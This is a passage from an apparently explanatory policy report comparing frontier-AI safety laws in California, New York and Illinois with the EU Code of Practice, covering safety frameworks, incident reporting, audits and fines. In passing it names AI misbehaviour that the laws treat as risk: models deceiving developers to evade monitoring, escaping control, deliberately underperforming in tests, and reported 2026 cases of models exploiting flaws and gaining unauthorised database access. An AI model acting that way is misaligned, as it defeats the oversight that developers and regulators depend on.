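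The attorney general could act against a framework that left out one of the ten subjects, because the act penalises failure to publish a compliant document. It would be much harder to object to a threshold for being too high, because the act gives no benchmark to compare it with. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the SB 1047 clause that would have let courts weigh a protocol's quality.

The review is the closest the act comes to a checkpoint. It applies to extensive internal use as well as release, and a developer may use a model internally for months before customers see it. But the act does not define "extensively", specify who must conduct the review, or forbid the developer to proceed after a bad result. A developer could conclude that its safeguards were inadequate and release the model anyway, unless its own framework prohibited that. The main deterrent would be embarrassment, because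 the developer would then have to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results.

### Changing the framework

Each large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need permission to make the change. The act sets no standard for the justification and applies the same rules whether the change weakens or strengthens a commitment.

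Because a company has 30 days to publish a changed framework, it could weaken its framework, release a model the next day that the old version would have blocked, and publish the new version a few weeks later. The act does not say which version governs in the meantime. The attorney general could argue that the company had to comply with the framework that was public at the time, and the company could reply that the act expressly allows it to publish changes afterwards.

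The ban on false statements gives the published documents some extra force. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. A company that loosened a threshold for commercial reasons but gave a scientific justification in public could therefore be breaking the law. However, the ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and because the field has few settled tests, a wide range of opinions about a model may be reasonable.

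### Reports on released and unreleased models

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the document that leading developers already publish with each model.

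Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, the act does not entitle the attorney general to see that version on request.

The public learns much less about internal use. Letting employees use a model does not count as deploying it, so it does not trigger a transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.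 The developer decides how thorough its assessments are, because the act requires only that it summarize "any assessment" it makes.

### Critical safety incidents

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports to the office, but it is only required to review developers' reports.

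Four kinds of event count:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the company's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

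Only the deception category can apply before anybody is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have nothing to report, at least until someone used the copy to injure people. The third category also excludes a loss of control that wipes out a company's records but physically harms nobody. The July bill would have covered both events. It would also have treated any real-world deception of this sort as an incident, without requiring proof of higher catastrophic risk. The law's narrower wording mattered in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

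A rule that generally requires an injury before an incident must be reported also fits poorly with the working group's purpose. Bommasani and colleagues wanted incident reports so that the state could learn how models fail, and the July analysis quoted them on the value of collecting near misses. Aviation regulators, for example, learn a great deal from planes that almost collide. California's rule will produce few reports, and most will come too late to prevent the first serious accident.

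### Whistleblowers

The working group had noticed a gap in ordinary whistleblower law, which often protects people who report illegal acts. Releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous but legal. SB 53 closes this gap for large developers by making a breach of the framework a violation of the act, so an employee who reports the breach is reporting a violation of law.

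SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and, in most cases, share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

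If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court can award the employee's legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

However, few people qualify for the act's whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry sought. Contractors lost protection in September, including outside specialists who test models for dangerous abilities and are among the most likely to see a problem. An engineer outside a safety role can still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a violation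 of SB 53, but does not get the act's special protection for reporting a grave danger that breaks no law.

### Penalties

A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. The act does not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a company that releases a model in breach of its framework commits a single violation or a new one every day the model stays available.

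For a company just large enough to face the fine, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. The fines in SB 1047 were far larger but usually depended on harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's smaller fine is easier to impose because it requires no harm. The bigger difference is that SB 53 drops SB 1047's court orders to stop a release. It provides only the fine for breaching a framework, although the state can still use any remedies available under other laws.

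### Implementation in 2026

The act took effect on 1 January 2026. The fullest account of how the state might carry it out is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer, published in November 2026. The study treats several basic questions as undecided, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework needs to be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. If the state accepts a framework of a few general paragraphs, the duty to follow it will rarely constrain the developer.

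Ziosi and colleagues called SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be the last. They wrote that in the year after Newsom signed it, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, dangers that had previously been hypothetical. They concluded that California needed to ensure government receives enough information about serious incidents, find better ways to evaluate models, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

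These authors know the law well, but they have ties to it. Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 expert report and Cuéllar was one of its three leaders. By the time the study appeared, Cuéllar had joined Anthropic, which must obey the act, and another author, Michael Chen, had joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. Their admission that the state may be getting too little information about incidents is more telling because they favour the general approach.

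Official evidence is still scarce. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must produce yearly anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints, starting 1 January 2027. By the same date, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to redefine who is covered. The July bill would have let the attorney general make that change by regulation, but the change now requires a new statute.

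### Whether companies are grading themselves

The best-known criticism of SB 53 appeared in the legislature's paperwork. In July, Bennett compared a developer that assesses itself without oversight to a student grading their own exam, and used this to argue for the yearly audit that the September amendments removed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly argued that the final law requires companies to keep their commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check, so it relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The same document quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

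Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It also questioned whether disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, pointed out that California has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

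Defenders reply that disclosure produces the evidence needed to write better rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) made this case in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, soon after Newsom signed the act. Organisations that are usually wary of regulation have also supported the approach. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* welcomed the lack of technical mandates and release approvals because it leaves room to build later rules around demonstrated risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise called mandatory transparency the right starting point when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

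This defence works best for released models. Before the act, a large developer could release a powerful model without explaining how it had assessed the dangers, and the legislature found that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Now each large developer must publish a summary of its assessment with each such release, which outside experts can compare and criticise. The defence is weaker for internal use, where the evidence goes to a few officials in confidence. It is also weaker for accidents, because the state hears about little besides injuries, and a legislature waiting for demonstrated risks would want to know about the other accidents too.

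The other reply is that the act makes promises enforceable. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* described it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. A company with a precise framework now risks a fine and a public lawsuit if it quietly ignores a promise. But a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer "we will consider appropriate measures" to "we will not release the model".

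The July bill would have addressed this by having auditors report whether a developer had substantially complied with its protocol and where the protocol was too unclear for them to tell, but nobody has that job under the enacted law. California has since passed two laws on AI auditing, one creating state-approved auditors and the other a register of auditors from 2029, but neither requires a developer to hire one, according to Moses. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether independent verification should become mandatory. Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that by then California was among dozens of governments that wanted compulsory audits, and that lawmakers were still learning about their pitfalls.

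## The RAISE Act in New York, and the yearly audit Illinois added

In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after legislators agreed to replace it with a text based on SB 53. The replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026, omits this ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its own version of SB 53 in July 2026 and added a yearly independent audit, which early drafts of the RAISE Act had also included.

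### The ban in the June 2025 bill

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores said when he introduced it that AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. He did not list the bill's strictest clause, the ban on deploying unsafe models.

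The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a model when that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. Before deploying any frontier model, the developer also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against such a risk.

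The bill's text does not make the ban depend on the developer's own finding that a model is too risky, though MultiState described it that way. If the company in our running example had released its model before the safeguards were ready, the attorney general could have argued that the risk was unreasonable even if the company had concluded otherwise, and a judge would have decided. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so, as with SB 1047, no particular test result would have triggered the ban.

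The ban also covered a developer's own use of a model. "Deploy" included any use except to train or develop the model, to evaluate it or other frontier models, or to comply with the law. A company therefore could not have used a dangerous model in-house to write its software. Using the model to build its successor was probably covered too, because the exemption for development, unlike the one for evaluation, did not mention other frontier models.

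The attorney general could have sought a court order and a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation of these duties, or up to $30 million for later violations. SB 1047's fines had mostly depended on actual harm or an imminent threat, but these did not. Unlike SB 1047, the New York bill imposed no duties before training and did not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

The bill also limited a developer's responsibility for harm that other people caused with its model. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented it. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* (2025) presents the drafting as an attempt to answer specific criticisms of SB 1047.

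The RAISE Act, whose sponsors included Republicans, passed the New York Senate by 58 votes to 1 on 12 June 2025 and the Assembly the same day, according to PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. In a statement that day, Gounardes (2025) compared the bill's safeguards to seatbelts and airbags.

### How Hochul replaced it

A New York governor can have until the end of the year to act on a bill that passes in June, and can negotiate changes to it called "chapter amendments". The governor signs the bill as it passed, and in return legislators pass a second bill that amends it. The second bill can make technical corrections or, as with the RAISE Act, amount to a new law. Hochul had leverage because she could otherwise veto the bill.

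Technology groups spent the months after June asking Governor Hochul to do that. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) named among them NetChoice, a trade association, and the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" or any demonstrated urgency, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

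Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with wording taken almost verbatim from SB 53, as Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported. Legislators considered that too weak to accept. Anonymous sources told the AI policy publication Transformer that her draft went further than New York's own technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked, since the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's in negotiations. One source saw little difference between signing the draft and vetoing the bill, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, because the companies already had to do the same things in California. The draft would mainly have added a second attorney general who could punish them. Bores blamed pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers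 blame Big Tech pressure*.

Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memo, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". This had some basis, since the bill left developers to work out which safeguards were appropriate and which risks were unreasonable. The replacement lists ten subjects that every framework must cover, but it is no more specific about how safe a model must be. If vagueness had been the only problem, legislators could have kept the ban and defined its terms.

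The two sides settled in December. Legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, stricter wording for safety frameworks, fines for repeat violations that are higher than California's, and a new state office to administer the law. They gave up the ban and the coverage rule based on training costs, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025. The Senate approved the replacement on 28 January 2026, again by 58 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to PRIA's *New York S 8828*. As many senators voted to repeal the ban as had voted to create it, so the June vote is weak evidence that they were determined to have one. By January, though, they were voting on a deal their leaders had already made.

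The June bill was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, and Hochul signed the replacement eight days later. On a plain reading, a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models was therefore in force in New York for about a week. The ban probably had no practical effect, because everyone involved knew that the replacement was coming.

Both sides claimed success. Gounardes called the law "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Tech:NYC (2025) was pleased that the law now largely matched California's, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The law does exceed SB 53, the sponsors' point of comparison, in several respects, but it is much reduced from the June bill that companies had expected.

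### What changed between the two texts

The signed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the June article.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Developer may not deploy them | No ban |
| Companies with the full duties | More than $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates |
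| Cheaper models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if the computing power cost more than $5 million | Covered only if they pass 10^26 operations themselves |
| Casualties that count | 100 or more | More than 50, in a single incident |
| Safety document | Protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | A detailed description of how the developer handles ten subjects |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | No such duty |
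| State access to the full safety document | On request | No general right |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Highest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Attorney general may seek them | Not provided |

The signed text contains no weaker version of the ban. It does not mention a warning, although Route Fifty reported that developers would only have to give one as part of their safety plan. The closest provisions are the duties, taken from SB 53, to describe a review before release and to publish a summary of the risk assessments. As in California, neither duty stops a developer from releasing a model after a bad result.

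The change in the coverage rule frees some companies from the duties of large developers. AI startups can raise billions of dollars before they have much to sell, and Chinese developers often have lower revenues, as Route Fifty noted. Suppose a startup spends $300 million training a frontier model and has no customers yet. Under the June bill, it would have had all the duties of a large developer. Under the signed law, it must publish a basic report on the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. As in California, the law sets fines only for large developers, so the startup risks no fine under the act even if it does neither.

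The June bill also partly addressed Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous. It covered models made by "knowledge distillation", which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model can be far cheaper than the original and still be nearly as useful to somebody planning an attack. But the bill's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so it would not have covered distilled models made by small laboratories.

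The signed law's definition of harm counts smaller disasters than the June bill's did and adds the danger of a model escaping its developer's control, but it covers fewer crimes by models acting alone. The June bill included any crime in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The signed law lists cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft, which leaves out arson, for example. These differences matter less than they would have in June, because the definition now mainly determines which risks a company has to write about rather than which models it can't release.

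Comparing New York's incident rule only with California's can mislead, because the rule is stricter than California's but narrower than the one in the June bill. The New York State Senate press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California gives them 15 days. The deadline also starts when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company cannot put off reporting by investigating for months. Both are improvements on California's SB 53. But the signed law adopts California's list of critical safety incidents, most of which count only once somebody has been hurt. The June bill covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, unauthorised use of a model, and a model acting without a user's request. It required evidence that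 the incident increased the risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been injured. Under that bill, a developer would have had to report a foreign government's theft of a model's weights within three days. The signed law, like California's, requires no report unless the theft leads to an injury.

The signed law is stricter than the June bill in a few places. The June bill required developers to "implement" a safety protocol. The signed law also requires them to comply with their framework, and it fines large developers that do not. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of the risks from internal use. A developer that wants to send these less often than every three months needs the state's agreement, whereas in California it only has to tell the state.

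New York also rewrote the sentence that introduces the ten subjects. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company that writes only that it takes biological risks seriously and will consider suitable measures has arguably described an approach, but it would have more trouble claiming to have described in detail how it handles those risks. A court or regulator will have to decide how much difference the wording makes.

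The RAISE Act contains no special protection for whistleblowers, although California's law does. Early drafts included it and covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Bores's office told MultiState that New York's labour law already protected most or all of the same conduct. Most of the major developers are based in California, so this gap may affect few people.

### The office in the Department of Financial Services

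In California, an emergency agency receives the reports. New York's law creates a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to receive incident reports and the confidential summaries about internal use. From January 2028, the office will also publish a yearly report and may recommend changes to the law. Large developers fund the office in proportional shares, so it does not have to compete with other public services for state money.

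Each large developer must file a statement with the office every two years. It must list the company's name, addresses, contacts and main owners (for a private company, anyone with at least 5 percent). Without a current statement, the company may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York. This is the only rule in the signed act that makes it illegal to deploy a model without first satisfying the state, and it applies regardless of how dangerous the model is. A company that ignores the rule faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any fees it owes.

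The office's power to make rules could prove more important. It can adopt regulations to carry out the act, and it can consider requiring developers to report or publish more information. The act's examples are information about what happened after a critical incident, plans and protocols, and the frameworks themselves. The office could therefore restore some of the June bill's requirements without going back to the legislature, such as requiring developers to give the state their full safety document. It might also use its general rulemaking power to define "in detail". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) called the department's authority broad.

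The office can only make rules that implement the act's provisions, and none of those provisions concerns how dangerous a model may be when a company releases it. The extra requirements the act mentions are all about information, so the office probably could not use them to set a capability threshold or delay a release. If a confidential summary showed that a developer was about to release a dangerous model, the office could pass the summary to the attorney general, who could sue only if the developer had broken its own framework, made a misleading statement or violated some other duty.

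### The audit New York dropped

Published accounts of the RAISE Act give different impressions of whether it required an audit, but the text of the bills settles the question. In June 2025, Mondaq advised developers to identify qualified auditors. A year later, the law firm Latham & Watkins wrote in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* that Illinois's audit had no counterpart in New York law.

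- **27 March 2025:** The first version, published by the New York State Senate, requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit.
- **3 June 2025:** An amended version from the New York State Senate keeps the audit.
- **9 June 2025:** A further amendment removes the audit and the whistleblower protections. The legislature passes this version three days later.
- **27 March 2026:** The replacement text has no audit either.

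No enacted version of the RAISE Act has required an audit. The legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill, and Governor Hochul's amendments then removed the ban.

The audit in the early drafts was more demanding than the one Illinois later adopted, for two reasons. The auditor would have checked compliance with the whole section on developers' duties, which included the ban on releases that created an unreasonable risk. The auditor would therefore have had to assess that risk, as well as whether the company had followed its own procedures. The drafts also required each safety protocol to state its requirements in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Legislators removed both that requirement and the audit on 9 June.

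### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Most of it repeats California's SB 53, often word for word, including the definitions of a frontier model, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. Like New York, Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also charges large developers the cost of administering the law. Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out.

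The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and get it audited begin a year later. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may not see the first report until 2029.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that covers frameworks, public reports on models, summaries of internal risk assessments, and false statements. That section requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor must also check whether the developer did what it promised. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and include any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's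 internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, list the people who did the work, and disclose any conflicts of interest.

Illinois set more rules for the auditor than New York's drafts had. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

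To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may still require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or copies. These precautions are reasonable for a document that describes how a model could help make a weapon, but a ban on notes would seriously hinder an auditor trying to compare hundreds of test results with a framework.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. Officials can ask to see the report, but Illinois's act allows the developer to redact that copy too. New York's first draft would have given the attorney general the full report on request. Illinois's drafters may have expected officials to obtain unredacted reports, because the act exempts any that the state holds from public records requests. But no clause requires a developer to provide one.

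A developer that does not get an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the version of the bill the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage. Only the attorney general can sue. A critical audit report does not itself bring a fine, but the attorney general could use it as evidence that the company broke its framework.

The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. Its House sponsor, the Democrat Daniel Didech, called AI one of the most significant technological developments in history and warned that powerful systems carry risks. He had earlier proposed audits of large developers in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a broader bill that also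 covered chatbots and children. Pritzker said the law made Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", as quoted in JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

Illinois legislators had also considered using safety documents to protect developers. In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill would have protected a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms caused by its model, unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. This protection would have applied even if the protocol was poor, whereas Anthropic had told California in 2024 that a developer with a poor protocol should share the liability for a catastrophe.

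### What an audit of a self-written framework can establish

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described the law as a move from transparency to verification. That is right for some important facts. An auditor with access to internal records can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, and whether it ran them on the released model or an earlier version. The auditor can also check that the responsible executive approved the release, that the published summary matches the internal results, and that the promised security for the weights exists. Under SB 53, the state has no regular way to learn any of this. Under the Illinois law, a company tempted to skip a test before a profitable launch would know that an auditor was going to ask for the results.

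An audit of this kind cannot show that a company promised enough. The two hypothetical companies described earlier each have a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon. The first has promised to hold such a model back until outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards. If it releases the model when the testers have finished only half their work, its auditor should report a material deviation. The second has set its threshold at replacing a team of weapons scientists and promises that its executives will then consider further measures. If the company's tests show that its model falls short of that threshold and it releases the model with weak safeguards, its auditor may have nothing to report, even though this model is probably the more dangerous of the two.

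Financial audits avoid much of this problem because companies do not write the accounting rules that auditors apply to them. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but those cover how to conduct an audit, not how capable a model can be before it needs stronger safeguards. SB 315 does require frameworks to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. Auditors may therefore have more to check against as those standards develop, though developers still choose how to incorporate them.

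The audit could even encourage developers to make vague promises, because a published list of deviations is embarrassing. New York's early drafts guarded against this by requiring protocols that an outsider could check, and California's deleted audit clause would have had auditors point out unclear ones. The Illinois act does neither, and it uses California's looser wording, under which developers describe how they "approach" each subject. An auditor can recommend clearer procedures when reporting a material deviation. An audit firm that cared about its reputation might also refuse to certify compliance with a document that commits the developer to nothing, but the act does not require it to refuse.

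New York's wording may help Illinois's auditors. A large developer will probably publish one framework for every state, and from January 2027 it must be detailed enough to satisfy New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argued that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers operate their models everywhere. If so, Illinois's auditors will be checking a framework written to New York's stricter requirement. A published Illinois audit that found a broken promise could also give the attorneys general of California and New York a reason to investigate under their own laws, neither of which provides for an auditor.

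Even a thorough audit can do little to prevent a dangerous release. Audits take place once a year, while large developers release several models a year and do not have to wait for the auditor before launching one. An auditor who found a serious breach partway through an audit could not halt a release, and the act does not require the auditor to alert the state. The developer receives the report first and has 30 days to publish it. By then, the model may have been in use for many months, and if its weights are public, nobody can recall it.

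## The EU Code of Practice: a required risk judgement before a model proceeds

An Illinois auditor can report that a company broke its promises, but has no standard for judging whether the promises were strong enough. The EU's Code of Practice partly fills that gap by requiring a developer that signs it to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead, and to justify the decision to a regulator. The developer still writes its own criteria, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate the model itself, request its withdrawal and fine a company that refuses.

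### A binding Act and a voluntary Code

The legal duties come from the AI Act, which binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike the American definitions of catastrophic risk, the EU definition has no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

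Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. That threshold covered all the frontier models of July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). It is more flexible than the coverage thresholds in the state laws. The European Commission can amend it as technology develops, and a company above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. This allows the EU to cover the small but dangerous models that Newsom complained SB 1047 ignored, if someone notices them.

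*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act gives the providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

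Only the Code explicitly requires companies to hold back a dangerous model. Article 56 of the Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, and Article 55 lets companies rely on them until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Following a harmonised standard gives a company a legal presumption that it has complied with the Act, but following the Code does not, although some early commentary suggested otherwise.

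Breaking the Code is not automatically illegal. The Act imposes fines for infringing the Act or failing to comply with the Commission's requests, so the Commission would have to show that the lapse also breached Article 55. In California, by contrast, a large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53.

This arrangement seems to have come from a late compromise. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed untested rules for the makers of large models and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Negotiators added codes of practice for these models to the Act during the closed talks that produced the final text.

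### From the framework to the risk estimate

The relevant part of the Code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets out ten commitments. Yoshua Bengio, one of the three chairs who led the drafting, had endorsed SB 1047 the year before.

A company must first write a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. In it, the company describes and justifies its criteria for acceptable risk, outlines the safeguards needed at each level of danger, and estimates when its models will pass the highest level they have reached so far. During development, staff run quick tests at trigger points the company has chosen, such as a certain amount of training. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. California's attorney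 general has no comparable right to see the full document.

A signatory can revise its framework, but the new version must be at least state of the art, and the company must explain each change. Unlike California under SB 53, the AI Office therefore has grounds to object when a company weakens a commitment. At least once a year, the company must also check whether the framework is adequate and record any failures to follow it, with the reasons.

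The next step is to identify the risks. Every signatory must consider four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons significantly easier for malicious people to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks.
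- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The American laws do not list manipulation. The Code's cyber category is also wider, because it covers attacks that a person directs, like the hospital attack in the earlier example, if a model enables them on a large scale.

The company must then look for other systemic risks. The chapter's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to animals. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

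The developer then analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model and working out how the harm could happen. From this it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

The testing rules address some of the weaknesses that Karnofsky described in 2024. Testers must put at least as much effort and skill into drawing out the model's abilities as the relevant attackers would. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. For most risks, the chapter suggests giving testers at least 20 business days.

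Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A company can proceed without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. It can also proceed without them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The earlier model need not have gone through the Code's full process if it was on the market before the chapter was published and the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exemption spares companies from repeating the work for minor models, but it should rarely apply to a company's most capable new model, which will usually score higher than its predecessors.

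### The acceptance decision

Commitment 4 requires the company to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, which this report calls a risk acceptance determination. The company sets and applies its criteria under Measure 4.1 and acts on the result under Measure 4.2.

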